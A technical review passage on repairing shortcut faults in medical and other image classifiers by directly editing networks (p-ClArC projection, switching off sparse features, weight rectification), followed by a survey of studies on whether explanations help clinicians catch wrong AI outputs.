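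Testing on real patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer, with separate results for every combination of known shortcuts, provides stronger evidence than testing on edited images. Ideally, the patients come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Such patients are often scarce, and a repaired classifier that makes no errors on 60 patients with untreated pneumothorax could still miss almost 5% of such cases in use.

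## Can a fault be repaired by editing the model directly?

Most of the repairs described so far retrain at least part of the network. A hospital that bought a finished classifier may have neither the training images nor the software to do that, and withdrawing the classifier for weeks causes other problems. Someone with access to the network's internals can instead remove a direction from its activations, switch off a learned feature or rewrite the weights of one layer. These edits need few images, but a network uses the same internals for many classes, so an edit can also change outputs that were already correct.

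### Projecting out a direction

Class artifact compensation (ClArC) comes from Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. Its projective version, p-ClArC, keeps the trained weights and inserts one extra operation after a chosen layer. From images with and without the artifact, the engineer computes a concept activation vector and scales it to length 1 to get the artifact direction $v$. With $z$ as the average activation of the artifact-free images, the operation replaces each activation vector $a$ with

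$$h(a) = a - v\,v^\top(a-z) = (I-vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z$$

The product $v^\top(a-z)$ measures how far an image lies from the average artifact-free image along $v$, and the formula subtracts that amount. Every image ends up with the same value along $v$, so later layers can't use that direction to detect the artifact. The components at right angles to $v$ don't change.

The method assumes that the network encodes everything else it needs at right angles to $v$. Anders and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They illustrate the method with two-dimensional data in which the class signal runs along one axis and the artifact along the other, so the projection leaves the class signal intact.

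The result changes with the angle between the two directions. Suppose an X-ray classifier reduces each image to an activation of two numbers, adds them, and reports "ill" when the sum exceeds 5. Illness adds (10, 0) to the activation and a hospital tag adds (6, 8), which gives $v = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. If one in ten artifact-free images shows an ill patient, $z = (1,\ 0)$.

| Patient | Activation before | Score before | Activation after | Score after |
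|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no tag | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.84 |
| Healthy, tag | (6, 8) | 14 | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.84 |
| Ill, no tag | (10, 0) | 10 | (6.76, −4.32) | 2.44 |
| Ill, tag | (16, 8) | 24 | (6.76, −4.32) | 2.44 |

For the ill patient without a tag, $v^\top(a-z) = 0.6 \times 9 = 5.4$, so the operation subtracts 5.4 times $v$, or (3.24, 4.32).

The tag no longer has any effect, so the healthy patient with a tag no longer triggers a false alarm. But the classifier now misses both ill patients, because illness had also moved the activation partly along $v$. The score gap between ill and healthy patients has shrunk from 10 to 1.6. A lower threshold would still separate them in this example, but a gap that small may not be enough with real, noisy activations. Refitting the last layer would work better, since the two groups are still 8 units apart after the projection, but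 that requires labelled images again. If the tag had pointed along (0, 1), the ill patient without a tag would have kept a score of 10.

### What the projection damages

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, measured this kind of damage on real images. They edited skin-lesion classifiers to suppress three artifacts: plasters, skin markers and light reflections. They then tested the classifiers on images with none of these artifacts, and on images that each had a reflection pasted on.

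As a remedy, they also tried applying the projection only under certain conditions, for example when the network predicts a class associated with the artifact or when a separate detector finds the artifact in the image. Each cell below gives the accuracy on artifact-free images, followed by the accuracy when every image has a reflection.

| When the projection applies | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
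|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.3%, 50.1% | 79.5%, 20.1% | 85.3%, 57.9% |
| Always | 61.0%, 45.1% | 63.8%, 56.8% | 51.5%, 51.7% |
| Class condition | 83.3%, 59.5% | 78.2%, 47.7% | 78.6%, 65.7% |
| Artifact condition | 83.0%, 46.2% | 79.2%, 27.6% | 83.5%, 59.8% |
| Both conditions | 83.0%, 50.3% | 79.2%, 27.4% | 84.4%, 63.0% |

Applying the projection to every image lowered accuracy on artifact-free images by 16 to 34 points. On two of the three networks, it also lowered accuracy on images with reflections, which it was supposed to improve. The EfficientNet's F1 score on artifact-free images, a measure that penalises ignoring a class, fell from 82.0% to 8.5%, which suggests that the edited network gave nearly every lesion the same label.

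This happened partly because the orthogonality assumption did not hold. Under that assumption, artifact-free images would all have about the same activation value along the reflection direction, but the values varied considerably. Some images with pale skin or white patches, which could matter for the diagnosis, had very high values. The direction was also imprecise. Bareeva and colleagues estimated it from pairs of images that differed only in the pasted reflection, but its average cosine similarity to the actual change in activations was only 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match.

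Damage may also grow with the number of artifacts suppressed. On synthetic pictures of ten kinds of bird, suppressing ten background objects at once cut the ResNet's accuracy on clean pictures from 93.3% to 3.6%, which is worse than guessing.

The conditions prevent most of this damage, but partly by leaving the fault unrepaired. With both conditions applied, the ResNet scored 50.3% on images with reflections, about the same as without any edit. On VGG-16, the unconditional projection repaired far more (56.8% against 27.4%). If the artifact detector misses a reflection, the original fault remains, so the detector needs testing too.

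A class condition also helps when another class legitimately relies on the removed feature. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a network that uses hurdles to recognise horses. Suppressing "hurdle" may also suppress "stripes", which the network needs for zebras, so the edit should not apply when the network predicts "zebra". They did not measure this effect.

In the earlier comparison by Pahde and colleagues, p-ClArC had the opposite weakness, since it hardly changed how the networks responded to the added text. Bender and colleagues suggest a reason. When they applied projection to a simple classifier that reads a foundation model's representation, it removed 53.4% of the remaining error on synthetic pictures and 22.6% on hair colour, while retraining on their counterfactual images removed 84.7% and 70.6%. They attribute the difference to the foundation model representing a concept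 redundantly over several directions, of which projection removes only one. A single direction can therefore include features other than the artifact, such as pale skin, and still miss part of the artifact.

### Switching off a learned feature

Editing smaller units might do less damage. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits CLIP's attention heads (the parts that exchange information between image patches) into simpler components and sets those related to backgrounds to zero. This raised overall and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and worked better than removing whole heads.

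Sparse autoencoders provide another such unit. Ma and colleagues used their features to correct single outputs at run time, but an engineer can also switch a feature off permanently. The difficulty is finding the right one among thousands. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* narrows the search by tracing a class score back through the network. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running vector for every image patch, called the residual stream. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on this stream at each layer, then estimated how much a feature $u$ in one layer affects the class score $m$ through a feature $d$ in the next:

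$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

Here $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. The product approximates the part of the score that would disappear if $u$ were set to $u'$ and the change affected the score only through $d$.

The software picks the few features in the last layer that matter most for the class. It then works back to the first layer, picking the features in each layer with the strongest links to those already chosen. The resulting circuit is small enough for a person to read, and computing the links takes a few seconds per image. With three features per layer, the circuit for a freight car showed a final "freight car" feature that draws on graffiti, containers and wheels.

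The researchers did this for seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts, using one image per class. In each circuit, a person identified one spurious feature to switch off, such as graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus for "koala" and a water jet for "fireboat".

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| Seven features switched off | 0.848 | 0.904 |
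| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

The AUC measures how well the model separates pictures of the real object from pictures that contain only the spurious feature. SpuFix, an earlier repair that analyses all the training images of a class, is the researchers' upper bound. The edit achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement in AUC, even though its features were found in only seven images.

The accuracy column averages over all classes, so it doesn't rule out a large drop in the seven classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so these seven make up 350 of its 50,000 pictures. A drop of 0.001 in overall accuracy corresponds to about 50 pictures. If all of those were in the seven classes, accuracy there would have fallen by 14 points. Other classes may also need the removed features. For example, a water jet is legitimate evidence for ImageNet's "fountain" class.

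The comparison also doesn't test whether switching off almost any feature would have helped. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends switching off random features as a check, and describes a repair of text classifiers that passed it. Removing features selected by a person raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0% in one language model and from 18.2% to 50.0% in another, while removing random features left it poor. In the second model, however, a new classifier built from 20 hand-picked keyword directions reached 86.7% without editing the representation.

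### Rewriting one layer's weights

The third approach changes the weights themselves. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, start from a pair of images, one with the artifact ($\tilde x$) and a cleaned copy of it ($x$). The network already processes the cleaned copy properly, so the aim is to make it process the other image in the same way. The method has four steps:

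1. Find out how much each layer contributes to the difference between the two outputs. For the internal values $f_l$ of layer $l$, the software computes

$$M_i^l=\big(f_l(x)_i-f_l(\tilde x)_i\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial f_{l,i}}\Big|_{\tilde x+\alpha(x-\tilde x)}\,d\alpha$$

This method is integrated gradients with the artifact image as the starting point instead of a blank image. It multiplies the change in each internal value by the output's average sensitivity to that value along the path from the artifact image to the other image.

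2. Choose the layer. The software combines these attributions with the direction in which an edit of that layer would act, and picks the layer with the largest result.

3. Edit it. The layer's weights $W$ turn an input vector $k$, the key, into an output $Wk$, the value. Let $k^*$ be the key from the artifact image and $v^*$ the value from the cleaned one. The new weights are

$$W' = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

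where $C$ summarises the keys the layer normally receives, and the software chooses the vector $\Lambda$ so that $k^*$ now produces something as close as possible to $v^*$.

4. Measure the remaining gap between the two outputs and the loss in overall accuracy. If the gap is still too large and the loss is within an agreed budget, return to step 1, which may now select a different layer.

Comparing layers in step 2 relies on each layer's attributions adding up to the same total, $f(x)-f(\tilde x)$. Yang and colleagues offer a proof, but the sum is exact only if the internal values change in a straight line between the two images, which they generally don't in a deep network. The choice of layer was still fairly good in practice, matching the best layer to edit in 80% of the tests on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 and 50% on EfficientNet-B4, though these figures come from only five, five and two networks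 respectively.

The formula in step 3 also shows where side effects will occur. For any other key $k$, the layer's output changes by

$$W'k-Wk=\Lambda\,\big(k^{*\top}C^{-1}k\big)$$

The factor in brackets is near zero for keys unrelated to $k^*$, so most images pass through unchanged. It is large for keys that resemble $k^*$, so an image that produces such a key for a legitimate reason receives much the same correction as an image with the artifact.

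To test the method, Yang and colleagues pasted a logo onto some of the training images of one class, using half of them in CIFAR-10 and 60% in ImageNet. For the affected class, the table lists accuracy on images without the logo, then on images with it. A good repair makes these two figures equal without lowering the first.

| Repair (cleaned images used) | CIFAR-10, all classes | CIFAR-10, affected class | ImageNet, all classes | ImageNet, affected class |
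|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 94.4%, 100% | 69.0% | 81.3%, 91.7% |
| Fine-tuning (20) | 93.5% | 89.0%, 99.6% | 68.2% | 64.6%, 75.0% |
| p-ClArC (20) | 88.3% | 16.9%, 17.1% | 66.8% | 8.3%, 10.9% |
| a-ClArC (20) | 92.4% | 76.8%, 79.3% | 67.0% | 75.7%, 82.3% |
| Rectification (1) | 92.9% | 94.3%, 96.2% | 67.5% | 81.7%, 85.8% |
| Rectification (20) | 94.0% | 94.3%, 94.4% | 68.9% | 81.3%, 83.3% |

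With 20 cleaned images, rectification nearly eliminated the gap and had almost no downside. Even with one image, it outperformed the alternatives. However, the fine-tuning baseline was weak because it retrained only the last convolutional layer. The method also needs more than one cleaned image, since step 4 requires labelled images to measure overall accuracy.

p-ClArC closed the gap by destroying the class. On ImageNet it cut the affected class from 81.3% to 8.3%, yet accuracy over all classes fell by only 2.2 points. An engineer who checked only the overall figure could easily put that network back into service.

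The spurious score measures whether an image from another class would switch to the affected class if it had the logo, which these figures don't show. In a second experiment that comes closer, Yang and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding a logo to images from other classes and giving them all the same false label. On CIFAR-10, the logo then changed the output to that label 99.9% of the time. Rectification reduced this to 1.3% with one cleaned image and 0.3% with 20, compared with 6.2% for p-ClArC and 13.2% for fine-tuning. A backdoor is a cruder fault than most shortcuts, because the logo is the only thing in the image that predicts the false label.

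The skin-lesion results are closer to a practical problem. In the training data, coloured patches appeared only next to benign lesions. The unedited network was right on 87.5% of the images with patches and 61.5% of those without. An edit based on ten cleaned images changed these figures to 62.5% and 61.0%, and raised overall accuracy from 79% to 80%. The edit largely removed the reliance on patches, but the network was no better at recognising benign lesions than before. The comparison does not measure how often the network calls a malignant lesion benign because of a patch, which is the error that would harm a patient.

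On Waterbirds, rectification raised worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 69.2%, compared with 63.6% for GroupDRO. In Alavi's comparison on the same benchmark, GroupDRO and last-layer retraining both scored far above 69.2%. The networks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an engineer who has group labels should try retraining first.

### Before an edited model returns to service

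There is little evidence about how well any of these edits would work in deployed systems. The skin-lesion images come from a public research collection, although Yang and colleagues describe the task as a real-world problem. Neither their paper nor those on conditional projection and the residual replacement model report repairing a deployed system. The experiments described here also didn't test an edited network on images collected later or at a new hospital. The theoretical argument that rectification has small side effects assumes that the artifact appeared in the training data, so it doesn't cover, say, a border that a new scanner starts to add after deployment.

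The behavioural tests used after retraining also apply to direct edits, which need some further checks as well. The first is to compare accuracy on every class and known slice before and after the edit. The ImageNet result for p-ClArC is enough to justify this comparison.

Images where the removed feature is legitimate are easy to find, because they are among those the edit changes most. For a projection, the engineer can rank artifact-free images by the size of $v^\top(a-z)$ and look at the top few hundred. In the skin-lesion networks, this would probably have revealed the pale skin and white patches before anyone used the edited version. For a sparse feature, the engineer can look at the images from every class that activate it most strongly. Repeating the edit with random directions or features shows how much of the change is specific to the chosen one.

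Alarm thresholds also need resetting after an edit. In the two-dimensional example, the old threshold of 5 then missed every ill patient, although the scores still separated the groups. A runtime monitor that compares activations with a stored reference needs a new reference too, or it may raise alarms about the repair.

Finally, the hospital can run the old and edited versions side by side on current patients without acting on the new outputs. Any difference in accuracy must come from images on which the versions disagree, so experts only need to label those. If the versions disagree on 100 of 5,000 X-rays, and the edited one is right on 70 of them and the old one on 30, the edit has raised accuracy by 40 in 5,000, or 0.8 percentage points. Because the images are current, the comparison also reflects any shift in the data since training. It can't reveal errors that both versions make, such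 as those caused by a shortcut that the edit failed to remove.

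## Do explanations help people judge when a model is wrong?

An explanation of a deployed classifier's output is useful to a radiologist if it helps them better decide which outputs to accept. Most studies of explanations in medicine have measured outcomes that are easier to assess, such as whether clinicians find an explanation clear or say they trust the model.

### What clinicians report and what they do

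Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched five databases up to November 2025. They found 51 studies in which healthcare professionals evaluated explanations of AI for medical images, and rejected another 90 articles because no healthcare professional had evaluated the explanations. They then recorded the direction of each result that a study had measured directly:

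| Outcome | Studies measuring it | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only 11 of the 51 studies addressed "safety", which here means whether explanations reduce automation bias. Six tested it experimentally, and two of those found a benefit. The 24 positive results for trust don't show that explanations improve safety, because trust that rises equally for right and wrong outputs makes a clinician easier to mislead.

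The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions look more relevant, but some of the improvement may come from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations, because the review accepted comparisons with no AI as well as with unexplained AI. Ud Din and colleagues, whose study the review counts as positive, had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad attribution map. The prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 6.0 points gained, and the 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Ud Din and colleagues also report that when the maps led neurosurgeons to change their minds, 31% of the changes were incorrect.

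Clinicians' own ratings are a poor substitute for these measurements. In another reviewed study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of AI output. Asking them only whether the outputs were clear would not have revealed this.

Ud Din and colleagues arranged the studies on a ladder according to how close they came to clinical use:

| Level | What the clinicians did | Studies |
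|---|---|---|
| 1 | One to three specialists checked explanations by eye | 8 |
| 2 | Answered a questionnaire about the explanations | 13 |
| 3 | Made diagnoses in a controlled experiment | 12 |
| 4 | Made diagnoses and also gave interviews or thought aloud | 10 |
| 5 | Used the system with real or near-real patients | 4 |

The other four studies used specialised methods, such as eye tracking or consensus meetings. The 21 studies on the two lowest levels did not measure whether an explanation changed anyone's diagnosis.

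At the top level, a 2020 study gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients. According to the review, the physicians did not change their diagnoses even though the model was accurate. They may have ignored the predictions, or the predictions may mostly have matched their own diagnoses. The physicians also saw the heatmaps and predictions together, so the study can't separate their effects. Another top-level study, published in 2025 and about narrowed neck arteries, reported significantly better diagnoses across three centres.

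The review lists four prospective studies but elsewhere calls the emergency-department study the only one. Its counts of study designs and of bias ratings each add up to 52 instead of 51. Its largest study, with 118 participants, tested people without medical expertise, although the review was supposed to cover only clinicians. Without them, the total number of participants falls from 861 to 743.

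Most of the studies are also small, with a median of 10 participants. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk. They set their own sample-size cut-offs for these ratings, and judged for themselves whether each result was positive or mixed. An AI tool helped them screen articles and extract data, and people checked its work. The studies differed too much for a meta-analysis, so the counts give a small survey the same weight as a controlled experiment.

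Their search also missed some of the larger experiments. They say the largest test they found that compared separate groups of participants had 92 radiologists, but a randomised trial with 457 clinicians had ended in January 2023.

### Clinicians with a biased AI

That trial began in April 2022 and involved hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

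Each participant judged two cases without AI and six with AI predictions. A standard model supplied three of the six predictions, and a systematically biased one supplied the other three. By random assignment, 226 participants also saw image-based explanations and 231 did not. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the AI changed it by the following numbers of percentage points (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

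| Source of the predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, participants who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) includes zero. The trial doesn't prove that the explanations were useless, because at the upper end of that interval they would have undone almost two thirds of the harm. But participants with explanations were still less accurate than they had been with no AI, by 4.9 points even at the favourable end of the interval for that comparison, so a hospital could not have relied on these explanations as a safeguard.

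The participants were not radiologists, but the experiment with 92 radiologists gives little evidence that specialists are better at noticing a strange heatmap. Across 2,760 decisions about mammograms, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions reduced the radiologists' over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main counts because its explanations were designed by hand.

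More detailed explanations can reduce accuracy. In a 2025 study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, researchers added the suspected tumour's location to the AI's output, then a more detailed version with confidence values. Diagnostic accuracy was lower than with the simplest output. In another small study, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions, whichever explanation they saw. The review calls this uncritical acceptance, but it is inconsistent about whether the figure refers to deliberately wrong predictions or to predictions in general. This matters because accepting 86% of predictions could be sensible if most were right, but would be alarming if they were all wrong.

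An explanation can't serve as a safeguard if people don't consult it when they need it. A 2024 eye-tracking study found that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

### A heatmap before the diagnosis

In most of these experiments, participants see the prediction and the explanation together. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed them separately in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They gave 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones three sets each of arm or hand X-rays. Participants decided whether each image showed an abnormality, looked at the AI's heatmap and decided again. After going through the images, they saw the AI's diagnosis for the whole examination, with its percentage confidence, and made a final decision.

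The AI had done well on its laboratory test set but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. This makes the experiment unusually informative about wrong outputs. The table shows participants' average accuracy:

| Examinations | Before any AI output | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI incorrect | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
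| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| No abnormality | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

The heatmap alone did not help when the AI was correct, and it caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy on examinations with an abnormality. The stated diagnosis helped much more. It did not recover the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong, but that loss was not statistically significant.

Participants always saw the heatmap first, so the experiment can't show what the heatmap would have added once they knew the diagnosis. Viewing conditions were also poor. Forty of the 94 participants used a mobile phone, which may partly explain why accuracy was low even without AI.

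On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust in the AI fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. Lower trust was reasonable because the AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations, but trusting it less overall doesn't help people identify which of its outputs to reject.

### An improvement among dermatologists

The clearest positive result with specialists comes from skin cancer diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to decide whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Each dermatologist saw 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with only an AI's diagnosis and later with an explanation as well. The explanation named a visual feature that dermatologists already use to recognise melanomas or moles, and marked where the AI had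 found it. The AI could do this because the researchers had trained it partly on features that dermatologists had labelled.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The increase was statistically significant (p = 0.013), but it amounts to less than half an additional image classified correctly per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

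Everyone saw the unexplained version of the images first, so part of the gain could come from practice or a more careful second look. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because studies of radiologists suggest that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen. That evidence addresses concerns about memory better than concerns about practice. Showing half of the participants the explained version first would have addressed both.

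The researchers tracked eye movements with webcams for 51 participants and with a dedicated device for the other 25. In the webcam group, accuracy rose significantly, from 77.8% to 81.0%. In the device group, it rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not significant. The increases are similar, so the difference in significance may be due to the device group's smaller size.

An earlier study led by the same researcher found a smaller, non-significant benefit. It displayed every feature the AI predicted, including those with low confidence, while the newer study displayed only the one with the highest confidence. Chanda and colleagues suggest the longer list may have confused people. But the newer AI was also more accurate, and participants had fewer other tasks, so the shorter explanation is only one possible reason for the better result.

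### Does the content of an explanation matter?

If people use an explanation to check a model's output, a nonsensical explanation should make them more sceptical. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this outside medicine in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asking 1,058 online workers to guess the ages of people in photographs. One group had no AI help. Most of the other participants saw predictions from the same fairly accurate model, but with different attribution maps. Some groups saw that model's real map, others saw a map from a model trained to rely on the background, and others saw random blobs that avoided the face.

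| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and real map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and map from the background-reliant model | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from an AI introduced as "Pat" | 8.0 |
| Model's range of likely ages | 8.0 |

Chu and colleagues found that seeing a model's predictions made people more accurate, but adding any of the maps they tested made no significant difference. Giving the model a name and a picture worked as well as showing a real map of what it had used. The quality of the map also had no significant effect on trust, which they measured by how close people's guesses were to the model's. Participants rated how reasonable and easy to understand the maps were, giving the random maps an average of 4.71 out of 7 and the real ones 5.37.

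Some participants noticed the problem. One wrote that the model was poor at recognising faces, but that its ages sounded mostly right, so they "sort of went with it". This was sensible because the predictions were equally good in every group, so ignoring a bad map did no harm. More worryingly, bad maps did not significantly reduce trust even on photographs where the prediction was inaccurate. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about one year, but it could have missed smaller effects.

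Having people judge a case before they saw the AI's output made little difference here. Their average error was 8.5 years, about the same as when they saw the prediction at once. Showing a range of likely ages looks more promising. When the person was accurate and the model wasn't, most of the best-performing displays made people significantly less accurate, but the range did not. The range shows the model's uncertainty, which people need to know to decide how far to rely on the model.

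Newer clinical evidence suggests that other kinds of explanation may do better than attribution maps. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples or concepts have more potential to support decisions. The two studies with positive safety results both used contrasting or similar cases. In one, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of an attribution map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Comparing cases may make clinicians consider alternatives, which they can skip when they look at a heatmap.

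The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The two safety studies were small and had the same lead author. The review's strongest evidence for counterfactual images comes from the study with 118 participants. They preferred these images to attribution maps and reported more trust, but they were not clinicians, and the review does not count the study among those that tested safety.

In one study, however, six clinicians who saw prototypes (typical training examples) and scores for medical concepts became more confident in the AI's predictions, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this study under attribution maps, but its explanations used examples and concepts, so it counts against the idea that such explanations avoid automation bias.

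Studies of prostate MRI allow a closer comparison because the specialty and the task were similar. Two studies with ten participants each found that attribution maps received poor ratings or did not improve lesion detection. A third, with seven participants, reported better understanding and more accurate scoring with interactive concept-based explanations. The designs differed, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason for the different results.

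### Written reasons and a second opinion

Vision-language models answer questions about images and can explain their answers in words. These explanations are easier to read than a heatmap, but a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. The danger is greatest when the user can't see the image, as with an app that describes photographs to blind people.

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tried to counter this by showing a quality score beside each rationale. The score combines two measures. For visual fidelity, a language model turns the rationale $E$ into $K$ yes-or-no questions about the image, and a vision-language model looks at the image and answers them. The result is the share of "yes" answers:

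$$S_{\text{fidelity}}=\frac{\text{number of details confirmed}}{K}$$

The other measure, contrastiveness, estimates whether the rationale supports the chosen answer $a_0$ better than the alternatives. The software hides the possible answers wherever they appear in the rationale, then uses another model to estimate the probability that the remaining text implies each answer $a_j$:

$$S_{\text{contrast}}=\frac{P(E\text{ implies }a_0)}{\sum_j P(E\text{ implies }a_j)}$$

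In one example, a model wrongly answered that a photograph showed noon, citing the shadows and a clock on a building. Only half of the visual details in its rationale were confirmed, so fidelity was 0.50. The rationale implied "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but it also implied the correct answer, "afternoon", with a probability of 0.72, so contrastiveness was only 0.57. The product of the two scores is about 0.29, which clearly warns users that the plausible-sounding answer may be wrong.

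In the main experiment, participants saw a question, the model's answer and its rationale, but not the image, and judged whether the answer was correct. Each condition had 30 participants and 300 judgements per dataset. On A-OKVQA, a set of everyday photographs, adding the product score raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. The share of judgements in which they believed a wrong answer fell by 15.4 points, and the share in which they rejected a right one fell by 5.3 points. These figures exclude judgements that participants marked "unsure".

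This is good evidence for the scores but not for the rationales. The comparison group saw rationales without scores, and no group saw only the answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants would have done better without any rationale.

Much of the benefit may come from having a good estimate of whether the answer is right. When He and colleagues labelled the same scores as general "AI confidence", participants did about equally well. How well the scores matched actual accuracy explained about 60% of the variation in participants' accuracy. The fidelity score comes from another model, GPT-4o by default, which can see the image when the user can't, so it is in effect a second opinion. A useful comparison would be to show users that model's direct judgment of whether the answer is right.

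Results are less certain for the people most likely to need such a tool. On VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind and low-vision people asked about their own photographs, the product score averaged only 0.056 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 0.301 on A-OKVQA. He and colleagues attribute the small gap mainly to an answer key that marks some valid answers as wrong, and they report that participants still improved. But they did not test the scores with blind users.

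### Evidence that the user can read

Answers to questions about documents are easier to check, because the evidence is often a few words on the page. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a model that first produces a heatmap of the parts of the page relevant to the question, then draws a box where it predicts the answer will be. In the better of two versions, the software crops the page to that box, and the model reads its answer from the crop alone. The box is therefore faithful in the sense that the final step can't use anything outside it.

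Seventeen people evaluated 204 examples. They recognized 88% of the model's correct answers as correct and 91% of its incorrect answers as incorrect. When they saw only the explanations and had to work out the answer themselves, they got it right in 88% of the cases where the model had been right and 15% of those where it had been wrong. A useful explanation should produce this gap, since a box around the wrong part of the page doesn't support the answer.

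These detection rates are impressive, but the main paper describes no comparison group that worked without explanations. Some participants might have found the errors just by reading the page. Indrehus and colleagues write that their evaluation does not support concerns about excessive trust, partly because participants said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong. However, questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what people would do with hundreds of invoices to process.

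The restriction also makes the model less accurate. On a large collection of business documents, it answered 61% of questions exactly right, compared with 80% for a similar model that could use the whole page. Users would have more errors to catch, and whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how quickly they can check each box.

### Why the results differ

How often the AI is wrong in a study has a large influence on the result. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the AI is right with probability $a$. If an explanation raises people's acceptance of right outputs by $r$ percentage points and of wrong outputs by $w$ points, their accuracy changes by

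$$\Delta = a\,r-(1-a)\,w$$

An explanation that only persuades might make people 5 percentage points more likely to follow the AI, both when it is right and when it is wrong. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy would rise by 4 points, and the explanation would look helpful. With the radiographers' AI, which was right 57% of the time, the same explanation would add only 0.7 points. If the AI were wrong in most cases, the explanation would lower accuracy. Unlike overall accuracy, signal-detection measures can distinguish persuasion from better judgement.

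The dermatology results allow a rough version of this check. In the 753 cases with published agreement counts, dermatologists agreed with the AI 644 times without explanations and 658 times with them, an increase of 1.9 percentage points. If accuracy in these cases rose by the same 2.8 points as in the whole study, about 2.3 of those points came from accepting more correct diagnoses and only 0.5 from rejecting more wrong ones. This is only an estimate, because the two figures come from different sets of cases. It is consistent with the paper's eye-movement analysis, which found no significant difference between the two phases in cases where the AI was wrong.

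Accepting more correct diagnoses is a benefit, since a dermatologist who overrules a correct diagnosis of melanoma may miss a cancer. But a hospital that adds explanations to protect against a faulty model needs them to help dermatologists catch the AI's errors.

The task matters because it determines what an explanation lets a person check. A box around a date on an invoice lets the user read the date. A heatmap over part of a lung shows the radiologist where to look, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia. The dermatology explanations fall in between, because a dermatologist can check whether the named feature is present in the marked region. The best results so far come from tasks where checking is easy, but no experiment described here varied only how easy checking was.

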